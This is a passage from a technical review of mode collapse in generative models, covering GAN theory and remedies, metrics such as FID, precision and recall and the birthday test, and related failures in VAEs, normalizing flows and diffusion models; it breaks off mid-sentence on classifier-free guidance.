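Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, argued that the problem lies in what the discriminator measures. A generator with 100 random inputs can reach a surface of at most 100 dimensions, while the space of 64 by 64 colour images has 12,288. Real photographs also seem to lie close to a low-dimensional surface in this space. Two such surfaces hardly ever coincide, just as two curves drawn on paper usually cross only at isolated points. A discriminator can then separate real from generated images perfectly, and the JSD takes its largest value, log 2, even if the images look almost the same.

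To test this, they trained a generator, froze it and trained a discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's error quickly fell towards zero, even when the generator's samples were very good. The slope that the original 2014 loss passes to the generator shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps. This explains why training the discriminator to its optimum, which ought to prevent collapse, tends to stop the generator from learning.

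The result is also a problem for the definition in *PacGAN*. If real and generated images never coincide, the set of all possible real images has probability 1 under the data and 0 under the generator. Every such GAN would show (0, 1)-mode collapse, the most extreme kind, however varied its output. To be useful for images, the definition has to restrict S to recognisable kinds of image, which somebody has to choose.

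Arjovsky and Bottou had a separate explanation for missing modes. It concerns the alternative loss from 2014, in which the generator lowers −log D(G(z)). They proved that, with an optimal discriminator, the slope of this loss equals the slope of

KL(p_g||p_data) − 2·JSD(p_g, p_data)

The KL term is the reverse KL, which penalizes a model only slightly for omitting parts of the data, and the JSD treats omissions and unrealistic samples alike. They concluded that this explains why GANs make good-looking images and drop modes.

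This explanation has two problems. The proof requires distributions that overlap, but they argue in the first half of their paper that real and generated images hardly overlap. Even where the formula holds, it doesn't favour collapse in a flexible generator. If the data are half A and half B, a generator that always produces A gets 0.69 − 2 × 0.22, or about 0.26, while a balanced generator gets 0. The slope points towards balance from any mixture of A and B.

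Goodfellow observed in 2016 that GANs collapse even when they target forward KL, and that they often produce fewer modes than the JSD would favour. These observations also count against the divergence as the main cause of collapse. Metz and colleagues likewise wrote that trained GANs normally fail to cover the whole distribution, even with forward KL as the target.

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) proposed replacing the JSD with the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If the two distributions are pictured as piles of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels.

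In their example, the data lie evenly along a vertical line at horizontal position 0, and the model's output lies along an identical line at position θ. Unless θ is exactly zero, the lines share no points. An equal mixture of the two distributions then has half of each one's density on its own line, so both KL terms in the JSD are log 2. The JSD is their average, so it is about 0.69 at both θ = 1 and θ = 0.01. Its slope is zero between these positions, so gradient descent doesn't move the model's line closer to the data. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, because all the probability mass has to move that far, and it falls from 1 to 0.01 as the lines approach each other.

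The Wasserstein distance also penalizes missing modes, but the penalty depends on how far they are from what the generator produces. If the data are half A and half B and the generator produces only A, half of the probability mass has to move from A to B, so the Wasserstein distance is half the distance between A and B. The penalty is therefore large for a missing kind of image that differs greatly from everything the generator produces, and small for one that closely resembles something it does produce. The JSD is 0.22 in both cases.

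Finding the cheapest plan directly is impractical for images. Arjovsky and colleagues used a theorem that turns the search into a task for a network:

W(p_data, p_g) = max over f of E_data[f(x)] − E_g[f(x)]

The maximum is over functions f whose values at any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. In the two-line example with θ > 0, one such function is the negative of the horizontal position. It averages 0 on the data and −θ on the model's output, so the difference is θ, the correct distance. A network called the critic learns f. Unlike a discriminator, which outputs a probability, the critic can output any number.

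In each round, the critic takes five steps to widen the difference between its average scores for real and generated images. After every step, the program clips each of the critic's weights to between −0.01 and 0.01, which limits how fast its scores can change as the image changes. The generator then takes one step to raise the critic's scores for its images. Arjovsky and colleagues called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit but kept it because it was simple and worked well enough.

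"Wasserstein GAN" argued that the new distance makes collapse impossible if the critic is trained to its optimum, because collapse comes from training the generator against a fixed discriminator. This claim is too strong, because even an optimal critic can have a single highest-scoring image, and a generator trained against that critic for long enough would produce only that image. Retraining the critic after each small generator step prevents this. The advantage of the Wasserstein distance is that a well-trained critic still gives the generator a useful gradient, which a near-perfect discriminator does not.

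Arjovsky and colleagues trained Wasserstein GANs on photographs of bedrooms with three generator designs and reported no evidence of mode collapse in any experiment. An ordinary GAN with the simplest design collapsed noticeably. They checked for collapse by looking at samples, which can reveal severe collapse but not the loss of some modes among many.

Later that year, *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) reported that the method could still produce poor samples or fail to converge, often because of clipping, and replaced clipping with a penalty on the size of the critic's slope. Lin and colleagues tested this version with small networks on a dataset with 1,000 known modes. It recovered 314 of them, and packing four images at a time raised this to 966. Since packing helped so much under a Wasserstein loss too, the JSD can't be the whole explanation.

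### Mapping images back to inputs

VEEGAN (Srivastava et al., 2017) adds a third network, trained to undo the generator by turning its images back into the random inputs that produced them. No network can do this if the generator turns many inputs into the same image, so this part of the training discourages the generator from doing so. A generator could still pass by producing tiny variations of a single image. VEEGAN therefore also requires the third network to turn real images into what look like ordinary random inputs. Real images unlike any the generator produces are likely to fail this test.

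An earlier design, adversarially learned inference (ALI), also has an encoder. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, ALI recovered 24.1 of the 25 clusters on the grid, compared with 17.3 for the ordinary GAN. On the ring, however, it recovered only 6.6 of the eight clusters, compared with 6.3 for the ordinary GAN.

### A test with 1,000 modes

Researchers most often compared these repairs on stacked MNIST. Each image in this dataset uses three random images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as its red, green and blue layers. This gives 1,000 possible combinations of digits, all about equally common. After the GAN is trained, a separate classifier identifies the three digits in each generated image. In Metz and colleagues' version, a combination counts as a recovered mode if it appears at least once in 25,600 samples.

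The table gives the average number of modes recovered. The first column of results comes from a test in the VEEGAN paper, which Lin and colleagues repeated. The other columns come from their repeat of a test by Metz and colleagues, who used small networks with a discriminator a quarter or half the size of the generator.

| Method | VEEGAN test | Discriminator a quarter of generator | Discriminator half of generator |
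|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN, original figures | 99.0 | 30.6 | 628.0 |
| Ordinary GAN, repeated by Lin and colleagues | 78.9 | 78.5 | 487.7 |
| ALI | 16.0 | – | – |
| VEEGAN | 150.0 | – | – |
| Unrolled GAN (ten steps in the small networks) | 48.7 | 327.2 | 817.4 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 24.5 | 264.1 | 837.1 |
| Packs of two | 1,000.0 | 484.5 | 840.7 |
| Packs of four | 1,000.0 | 667.4 | 820.2 |

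Packing did best overall, but the ranking of the other methods depends on the test. Unrolling recovered half as many modes as the ordinary GAN in the VEEGAN test, but more than ten times as many in the small networks with the weakest discriminator. The comparison favours packing somewhat, because Lin and colleagues took the figures for unrolling from Metz and colleagues and trained their own small networks for five times as long.

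The size of the networks mattered as much as most of the repairs. Metz and colleagues found that an ordinary GAN of reasonable size recovered all 1,000 modes, so they used smaller networks to produce mode collapse that they could try to correct. Doubling the discriminator's size relative to the generator raised the number of modes the ordinary GAN recovered from 31 to 628, more than the smaller discriminator reached with ten unrolling steps.

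Counting a mode after a single appearance can also inflate the total. If 1% of the 25,600 samples were junk that the classifier read as random combinations, those 256 images alone would account for about 225 modes. Researchers therefore also reported the reverse KL between the generator's distribution of combinations and a uniform distribution over all 1,000. The ordinary GAN in the VEEGAN test had a reverse KL of 3.40. If that figure is in nats, its output was as concentrated as if it had produced only 33 combinations equally often, even though 99 appeared. With packs of two, the reverse KL was 0.06, so those generators covered the combinations almost evenly.

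*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic et al., 2018) tested whether newer versions of the GAN were better than the original when all were tuned with similar care. Most versions, including the Wasserstein GAN with and without clipping, could reach similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts, and none consistently beat the 2014 GAN with the −log D loss. The study bears only indirectly on mode collapse, because its main score combined image quality and variety and it didn't test packing, unrolling or VEEGAN. But it shows that the effects of better tuning can easily be mistaken for those of a better method, which is a particular concern for stacked MNIST because results on that test are so sensitive to network size.

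The problem was still open when Barsha and Eberle (2025) surveyed its causes and the shortcomings of existing remedies in *An In-Depth Review and Analysis of Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks*. They define mode collapse as a failure to produce outputs that capture every aspect of the real data's diversity. This definition covers both a generator that misses one combination in a thousand and one that always draws the same dog.

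## 2017 to 2020: counting what a GAN leaves out

Researchers could count missing modes on stacked MNIST because they had built the dataset from 1,000 known combinations, but nobody has a list of the modes of natural photographs. A discriminator won't necessarily detect missing modes either. In the ideal game of 2014, it can always beat guessing unless the generator matches the data exactly. But Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a discriminator of limited size may do little better than guess against a generator whose support, the set of outputs it can produce, is fairly small.

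### The limited discriminator

Suppose a generator stores m images drawn at random from the data distribution and returns each equally often. A discriminator can distinguish its output from real data only if the discriminator's average score on the stored images differs from its average score on the whole distribution. For a single discriminator with scores between 0 and 1, the probability that these averages differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²), by Hoeffding's inequality.

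The generator must fool the discriminator at every setting of the discriminator's p weights. There are infinitely many settings, but nearby ones give nearly the same scores, so checking a fine grid of them is enough. The number of grid points grows exponentially with p, while the chance that any given point separates the m stored images from the full distribution by more than ε shrinks exponentially with mε². Once m exceeds roughly p/ε², multiplied by a logarithmic factor, probably no setting separates them by more than ε.

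More training photographs don't help, because the limit comes from the number of weights. Checking for copied training images doesn't help either, since the stored images can all be new.

With a million weights and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million images, which is a large collection but a small fraction of all possible photographs of faces. The theorem shows that a generator with this fault could get past the discriminator, but not whether training produces one. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) shows that even a restricted class of discriminators can tell any two different distributions apart if weighted sums of them can approximate every bounded continuous function. The two results are compatible because the difference such a discriminator detects may be smaller than ε.

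### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for small support in trained GANs with a test based on shared birthdays. If a generator produces N images equally often, the chance that s samples contain no duplicate is

(1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N) … (1 − (s − 1)/N) ≈ e^(−s²/2N)

This falls to one half when s is about 1.18√N, which gives the familiar 23 people for 365 birthdays. Conversely, if batches of s images contain a duplicate half the time, N is about 0.72s². Arora and Zhang rounded this to s². Their procedure has four steps:

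1. Draw s images from the generator.
2. Have a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and judge whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches to estimate how often duplicates occur.

Arora and Zhang trained GANs on CelebA, a set of just over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Batches of about 400 faces from DCGAN contained a duplicate at least half the time, so they estimated that it could produce no more than about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than in the training set. A mixture of three DCGANs, a remedy they had proposed earlier with colleagues, did no better. ALI needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which suggests that it could produce about a million distinct faces. The nearest training photographs looked different from the duplicates, so the generators had not simply memorised the data.

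These estimates are rough. DCGAN produced duplicates in 90% of batches of 640, which by the formula above implies about 89,000 faces, while the batches of 400 implied 115,000. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a survey, gives batch sizes of 800 for DCGAN and 1,200 for ALI, but the July 2017 version of Arora and Zhang's paper gives 400 and 1,000.

For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they tested a Stacked GAN one class at a time. The batch size at which duplicates appeared more than half the time varied greatly:

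| Classes | Batch size | Batch size squared |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, bird, deer, ship | 500 | 250,000 |
| Dog | 300 | 90,000 |
| Horse | 200 | 40,000 |
| Cat, truck | 100 | 10,000 |
| Car, frog | 50 | 2,500 |

Arora and Zhang did not square these figures themselves. If the same rule applies, the generator was able to produce fewer distinct images of cars and frogs than the dataset contains (6,000 of each).

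They also varied the size of DCGAN's discriminator. The estimated support grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, as the limited-discriminator argument would suggest. They called this a crude first test, but the result agrees with the stacked MNIST experiments, where GANs with a larger discriminator recovered many more modes.

*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out that the calculation assumes all N images are equally likely. Suppose a generator produces one image 10% of the time and otherwise draws from an enormous range. Twenty samples have a 61% chance of including that image at least twice, and squaring 20 gives an estimated support of 400, which is far too low. Arora and Zhang replied that such a concentration would be a fault too. A low estimate is therefore good evidence that the output is concentrated, but weaker evidence that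 the generator can make only a few images.

The test also depends on what counts as a duplicate. Generated images almost never match pixel for pixel, so a person has to decide when two are close enough. People could not do this for variational autoencoders, whose faces were too blurry to compare. For a DCGAN trained on bedrooms, the most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which made up about 5% of the output. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) replaced the human judge with a face-recognition network and estimated a support of 60,000 faces for a generator trained on 20,000.

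### One number for quality and coverage

Most papers of the period reported the Inception Score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) or both. The two metrics rely on Inception, a network trained to classify photographs.

The Inception Score, which Salimans and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses the probabilities p(y|x) that the classifier gives to each label y for an image x:

IS = exp( E[KL(p(y|x) || p(y))] )

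Here p(y) is the average of these probabilities over all generated images. The logarithm of the score equals the entropy of the labels over the whole collection minus the average label entropy for a single image. The score is therefore high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images belong to many classes. With ten classes, the maximum score is 10, which a generator can reach by repeating one clear image per class. The score also doesn't compare generated images with real ones.

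FID does make this comparison. The program passes real and generated images through Inception and records the activations of one layer, which serve as each image's features. It then summarises each collection by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

The subscripts r and g stand for real and generated, and a lower FID is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a model with too little spread (standard deviation 0.5) has an FID of 0.25, as does a model with too much spread (1.5) and one with the right spread but a mean of 0.5.

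Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, found that sets of images with different faults can have similar FIDs. Two GANs trained on handwritten digits both had an FID of 49, but one produced clear examples of only some digits and the other produced poor examples of all ten. In another test, the target was five classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. Real photographs from only four of these classes had about the same FID as real photographs from all five plus an extra class.

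### Precision and recall

Sajjadi and colleagues proposed reporting quality and coverage separately. A model Q has precision α at recall β with respect to data P if both distributions contain a common part μ:

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P and Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q

The remainder ν_P is data that the model misses, and ν_Q is output that doesn't belong to the data. Different choices of μ give different pairs of α and β, so the result is a curve. For any λ above zero, one point on it is

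α(λ) = Σ min(λP(x), Q(x)) and β(λ) = α(λ)/λ

The highest precision on the curve is the share of the model's output that lies in the support of the data, and the highest recall is the share of the data in the support of the model. The table shows three models of data that is half A and half B. The last column gives the point on the curve where precision and recall are equal.

| Model's output | Highest precision | Highest recall | Equal point |
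|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, B and junk, a third each | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 90% A, 10% B | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

The model in the last row has a precision of 1 only up to a recall of 0.56, and its precision falls to 0.2 at a recall of 1.

To apply this to images, Sajjadi and colleagues sorted the features of real and generated images into 20 clusters and treated each cluster as one value of x. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues found that when a generator's images are very similar, they can form clusters that contain no real images, and the method then reports low precision even though the images are good. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) kept the curve but replaced the clustering with a classifier trained to separate real from generated images.

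Kynkäänniemi and colleagues dropped the curve and estimated only its highest precision and highest recall. They drew a sphere around the features of each real image, just large enough to reach its third-nearest real neighbour, and treated all the spheres together as the region of real images. Precision is the share of generated images inside this region. Recall is the share of real images inside the region built the same way from generated images. They used 50,000 images of each kind. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, an exact recall of 0.7 would mean (0, 0.3)-mode collapse.

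"Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models" (2019) compared four versions of StyleGAN, a GAN that draws faces. One version made good faces with moderate variety, and another made varied faces that were nearly all distorted. The two versions had almost equal FIDs, but the one with distorted faces had much lower precision. For BigGAN, a large GAN trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, recall was very low for lemons and broccoli even though FID was good. FID measures distance in feature space, so when a class doesn't vary much, missing much of its variety raises FID only slightly.

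The new measure also supported an earlier fix, a layer that gives StyleGAN's discriminator the standard deviation across a batch. Removing this layer raised precision and lowered recall.

### Missing objects and missing classes

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) examined which kinds of object a GAN leaves out, which can't be learned from a recall score such as 0.6. They ran 10,000 real and 10,000 generated scenes through a network that labels every pixel with one of 336 kinds of object, then compared the area that each kind covered in the two sets.

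Progressive GAN generated too few people, cars and fences in its church scenes, and too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps in its bedrooms. Bau and colleagues also summarised the differences by applying the FID formula to object areas instead of Inception features. For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. StyleGAN still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people. Two random samples of real bedrooms differed only slightly, so sampling noise doesn't explain these gaps.

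An object could be missing from the counts because the generator draws it so badly that the labelling network fails to recognise it. Bau and colleagues therefore took real photographs that contained the missing objects and searched for the closest image the generator could make. Searching the whole generator was too difficult, so they searched only its later layers. These layers can make any image that the full generator can, so if they can't make an object, the generator can't either. The closest images usually left out the person or the fence entirely and filled the space with plausible scenery. The same search reproduced the generator's own images almost perfectly, which suggests that it wasn't just missing images the generator could make.

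Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, tested coverage by replacing every photograph in ImageNet's training set with a generated image of the same class, training a classifier on the result and measuring its accuracy on real photographs. With real training images, the classifier's first guess was right 73.1% of the time. With images from BigGAN-deep, a deeper version of BigGAN, accuracy fell to 42.7% overall and to 0% for balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas.

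VQ-VAE-2, a model trained by a form of maximum likelihood, reached 54.8% and had no class at 0%, though its FID was much worse than BigGAN-deep's (38.05 against 11.78). Maximum-likelihood models did not always score higher than GANs. On CIFAR-10, two GANs reached 72% and 76%, while PixelCNN, a maximum-likelihood model, reached 64%.

Low accuracy can come from poor images as well as from missing variety, and a generator that memorised the training set would score as well as real data. The best evidence that the score responds to variety is an experiment in which Ravuri and Vinyals deliberately reduced BigGAN-deep's variety.

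### Truncation

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN and a way to trade variety for quality after training. The generator's random inputs normally come from a bell curve centred on zero. With the "truncation trick", the program redraws any value whose size exceeds a threshold. A low threshold leaves only inputs close to zero, which tend to give better but more similar images. As the threshold approaches zero, the images within a class become almost identical.

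BigGAN's images at 128 by 128 pixels had an Inception Score of 99 and an FID of 8.7 without truncation. Mild truncation improved these to 127 and 7.7. The threshold that maximised the Inception Score raised it to 206 but worsened FID to 25. Ravuri and Vinyals repeated the exercise with BigGAN-deep at 256 by 256 pixels and added their own score. Lower settings in the table mean stronger truncation:

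| Setting | Inception Score | FID | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 339 | 20.8 | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 316 | 14.4 | 15.7% |
| 1.0 | 215 | 7.4 | 39.1% |
| 1.5 | 109 | 11.8 | 42.7% |
| 2.0 | 50 | 28.7 | 41.0% |
| Real images | 332 | 2.5 | 73.1% |

Each of the three measures gives its best score at a different setting. At the 0.2 setting, the images have a higher Inception Score than real photographs, yet a classifier trained on them is almost useless. All five rows for BigGAN-deep come from the same trained network, so a lack of variety in published samples doesn't by itself show a fault in training.

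Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how the images are used. When Ravuri and Vinyals added generated images to the real training set instead of replacing it, the real photographs already supplied variety, so the most strongly truncated images worked best, raising top-five accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

StyleGAN has a different version of the trick. Its first layers turn the random input into an intermediate list of numbers w, and the program moves w towards its average w̄, with the formula from *TopP&R* (2023):

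w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting ψ to 1 changes nothing, while setting it to 0 gives the same w′ for every input. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured high precision and zero recall at ψ = 0. Diffusion models later gained a comparable control called guidance.

### Faults in the measures

FID can penalise differences that people hardly notice. Ravuri and Vinyals used VQ-VAE-2 to compress and rebuild the ImageNet photographs, which gave nearly identical copies. The copies had a worse FID (8.7) than BigGAN-deep at setting 1.0 (7.4), but a classifier trained on them reached 69.9% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for one trained on BigGAN-deep's images.

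Recall in Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' version measures only how far the output extends, not how often each kind appears, so the model that produces 90% A and 10% B would have perfect precision and recall. When they replaced a random share of StyleGAN's intermediate lists with the average, part of the output became a single repeated face, yet recall rose slightly. The birthday test would easily detect this fault because it is sensitive to repetition, but it does not measure whether the images that do vary cover the data.

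A single isolated generated image can also inflate recall, because its sphere is large. Suppose that images have a single feature, with real images at 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13 and generated ones at 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. If each sphere reaches the nearest neighbour, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, as it should be for a generator that misses the second group. If the last generated image moves from 3.5 to 8.5, where there are no real images, its nearest neighbour is 5.5 away. Its sphere then covers the whole second group, and recall rises to 1. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues knew that isolated images get large spheres. They argued that this matters little for precision over a large collection, but they discarded the larger half of the spheres when scoring single images. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposed replacing precision and recall with two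 new measures, density and coverage.

*Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (2023) showed that when images have many features, two models whose supports are equally far from that of the data can have very different precision and recall. For example, if the data fill a ball of radius 1 evenly, a model that fills a ball of radius 0.99 has perfect precision, and its recall is the share of the larger ball's volume that it covers. This is 98% in two dimensions, but 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, in 1,000 dimensions. A model with radius 1.01 has perfect recall and almost no precision. A tiny error in scale can therefore look like near-total mode collapse if the model's ball is too small, or like almost entirely unrealistic output if it is too large.

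More recent work tries to locate the missing regions directly. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) estimates, for each image, the ratio of the data's density to the average of the data's and the model's densities. A value near 2 marks a region the model misses, and a value near 0 marks output that doesn't resemble the data. This ratio is twice the score of the optimal discriminator from 2014, so a small network trained to estimate it could fail to detect a lack of variety for the reason Arora and colleagues gave.

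## Autoencoders, flows and diffusion models, 2013 to 2026

Recall and the other measures developed for GANs apply to any model that produces samples, so researchers could use them to compare GANs with other generative models. In *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs*, Xiao, Kreis and Vahdat (2021) argued that an image generator should make good images, cover the data and run fast, but that existing models usually fell short on one of these, a problem they called the generative learning trilemma. GANs are fast and make good images but cover the data poorly. Variational autoencoders and normalizing flows cover the data but often make poor images. Diffusion models make good images and cover the data but are slow.

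The table gives some of their figures for CIFAR-10. A lower FID is better, and recall is the version by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues.

| Model | Type | FID | Recall | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | 8.32 | 0.41 | 1 |
| StyleGAN2 with adaptive data augmentation | GAN | 2.92 | 0.49 | 1 |
| NVAE | Variational autoencoder | 23.5 | 0.51 | 1 |
| DDPM | Diffusion model | 3.21 | 0.57 | 1,000 |
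| Denoising diffusion GAN | Hybrid | 3.75 | 0.57 | 4 |

DDPM took 80.5 seconds to generate 100 images, compared with 0.04 seconds for StyleGAN2. The models' ranking by recall fits the trilemma, but NVAE's recall is only 0.02 higher than that of the better StyleGAN2. Poor image quality can also lower recall, since distorted images have features unlike those of real ones.

### Variational autoencoders: blur and posterior collapse

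A variational autoencoder (VAE), a design from 2013, consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a distribution q(z|x) over short lists of numbers z, called codes. The decoder turns a code into a distribution p(x|z) over images. To make a new image, the program draws a code from a fixed distribution p(z), usually a bell curve, and runs only the decoder. The probability of a training image is intractable, so training raises a lower bound on its logarithm, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

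log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) || p(z))

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image from its codes. The second keeps those codes close to the distribution the program later draws from. Training averages the bound over all training images. If the decoder gives almost no probability to one kind of image, the first term is very negative for every image of that kind, so the objective discourages mode dropping.

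Autoencoders usually fail by producing blurry images. In a common design, the reconstruction term amounts to a squared error for each pixel. Suppose two images share a code, and a pixel is black (0) in one and white (1) in the other. Drawing it grey (0.5) gives an error of 0.25 for each image, while drawing it black or white gives an average error of 0.5. The decoder therefore learns to draw the average of the two images, which resembles neither.

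VAEs also suffer from posterior collapse, a different failure with a similar name. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines it as the state where q(z|x) = p(z|x) = p(z) for every x. The codes then contain no information about the images, and the decoder ignores them. The usual sign is a KL term close to zero during training. Posterior collapse is particularly common in VAEs for text, according to *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019). A text decoder can do well without a code if it predicts each word from the previous ones.

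Goodfellow and colleagues described the Helvetica scenario in much the same way, as a generator that turns too many values of z into the same output. But a GAN's generator has no other source of randomness, so its output loses variety when it ignores z. A VAE's decoder defines its own distribution over outputs, so after posterior collapse a text VAE is still an ordinary language model and can write varied sentences. However, its encoder no longer produces codes that are useful as a summary of the data.

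Posterior collapse can occur without mode collapse, as a small example shows. Suppose the data are single numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the decoder outputs wz plus noise of fixed variance σ², where z has variance 1. The model's output then has variance w² + σ². If σ² is 0.4, the best fit is w² = 0.6. If σ² is 1.2, the noise alone varies more than the data, so the best fit is w = 0 and z has no effect on the output. This is complete posterior collapse, yet the model's samples vary more than the data. An image VAE in this state could still appear to have mode collapse if the program showed only the decoder's mean image, without the noise.

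The example follows a rule that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*. Collapse begins when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix (the variance in the direction where the data vary most). They concluded that posterior collapse is more than a failure of optimization. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) had already proved, in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, that in linear VAEs the bound adds no local maxima to those of the likelihood. This counts against explanations that blame the bound, although the proof does not cover nonlinear VAEs. To address collapse, researchers have tried changing the weight of the KL term and using richer families of codes. As recently as 2026, *λ-VAE* offered a new account of the cause.

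### Normalizing flows: the same network with two objectives

A normalizing flow turns random numbers into a sample through a series of invertible steps. Running these steps backwards and tracking how much they stretch or squeeze space gives the exact probability density q(x) of any sample. Fitting a flow to data by maximum likelihood minimizes forward KL, so flows trained this way tend to cover the data.

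Physicists and chemists often face a different problem. They know the energy U(x) of every arrangement x of a set of atoms, and therefore its probability up to a constant, p(x) = e^(−U(x)/T)/Z, where T is the physical temperature in suitable units. But they have few samples, because simulations rarely cross from one stable arrangement to another. Reverse KL lets them train a flow without any samples from the target:

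KL(q||p) = E_q[log q(x) + U(x)/T] + log Z

The program draws samples from the flow, computes their densities and energies, and adjusts the weights to lower the average of the bracketed expression. The unknown log Z is constant, so it doesn't affect the adjustments. *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching* (2025) describes this method as the starting point for Boltzmann generators, which Noé and colleagues introduced for molecules in 2019. *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (2023) explains that training doesn't explore modes the flow has dropped, because all the training samples come from the flow itself.

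*Learning Interpolations between Boltzmann Densities* (2023) reports a test in which the target is four equally likely bell curves in the plane, centred at (±8, ±8), each with a standard deviation of 1. A flow trained by reverse KL collapsed. Neighbouring peaks are 16 standard deviations apart, and the density halfway between them is about 10⁻¹⁴ of its height at a peak. If a flow matches one of the curves exactly, log(q/p), where q is the flow's density and p is the target's, equals log 4, or 1.39 nats, at practically every sample it draws. A perfect fit to all four would reduce this to zero, but because the value is the same at practically every sample, its gradient gives training no direction.

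A flow can also lose modes it once had. In *Designing losses for data-free training of normalizing flows on Boltzmann distributions* (2023), fine-tuning with reverse KL gradually removed the minor modes from a flow for dialanine, a small molecule, until one mode remained in a two-dimensional projection. Sampling noise could contribute, because a mode that makes up 0.1% of a flow's output is missing from 77% of batches of 256 samples.

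Effective sample size, the common check on these samplers, can fail to detect missing modes. Users correct a flow's samples by weighting each one by p(x)/q(x), and the effective sample size measures how equal these weights are. In the four-peak example, a flow that matches one peak gives every sample the same weight, so the effective sample size is 100% even though three quarters of the target is missing. *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) calls this a "fake" effective sample size and shows that training with forward KL can produce it too. If the samples used to estimate forward KL include none from a particular mode, training doesn't penalize the flow for omitting that mode. Flows trained with forward KL missed modes on two test problems in the paper.

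Remedies therefore add information about where the modes are. Noé and colleagues mixed forward and reverse KL, using a small set of samples for the forward part. The review *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) describes annealing, which trains the flow on a series of distributions that gradually change into the target. *AdvNF* (2024) adds adversarial training to flows and reports much less mode collapse than with reverse KL alone.

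### Diffusion models: denoising every example

To train a diffusion model, researchers add a random amount of noise to each training image and have a network predict the noise. The loss is the squared error of the prediction. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at a time. Training uses every image in the dataset, so a network that has learned nothing about lizards makes large errors on the noisy lizard images. Xiao and colleagues write this training objective as a sum of forward KL divergences, one for each denoising step. Researchers often give some noise levels more weight than the likelihood bound would, to improve image quality, but they still average the loss over all the training images.

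Diffusion models are also trained with squared error, which made VAE images blurry, but they avoid the blur by generating an image in many small steps. When an image is very noisy, the network's best guess at the clean image is a blurry average of many possibilities. The program moves only a short way towards this guess before running the network again. Xiao and colleagues explain that the possible results of a small enough step form a single bell curve, which the model can represent. If the step is large, there may be several separate possibilities, which a single bell curve fits badly. Early diffusion models therefore needed hundreds or thousands of steps.

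A diffusion model trained this way covers its data fairly well, but developers usually sharpen its output during sampling, compress it into a faster model, or fine-tune it to score well on a reward. Each of these can reduce the variety of the samples users see.

### Guidance

GANs had truncation as a way to trade variety for quality, and diffusion models at first had no equivalent. Reducing the noise during sampling made the images blurry. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network both with and without class labels by randomly removing the label during training. At each sampling step, the program runs the network twice and combines the two noise predictions:

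ε̃(x, c) = (1 + w) ε(x, c) − w ε(x)

Here c is the label or prompt, and w sets the strength of the guidance. At w = 0 the formula leaves the model unchanged. Larger values exaggerate the difference that the prompt makes. In the ideal case, this corresponds to sampling from

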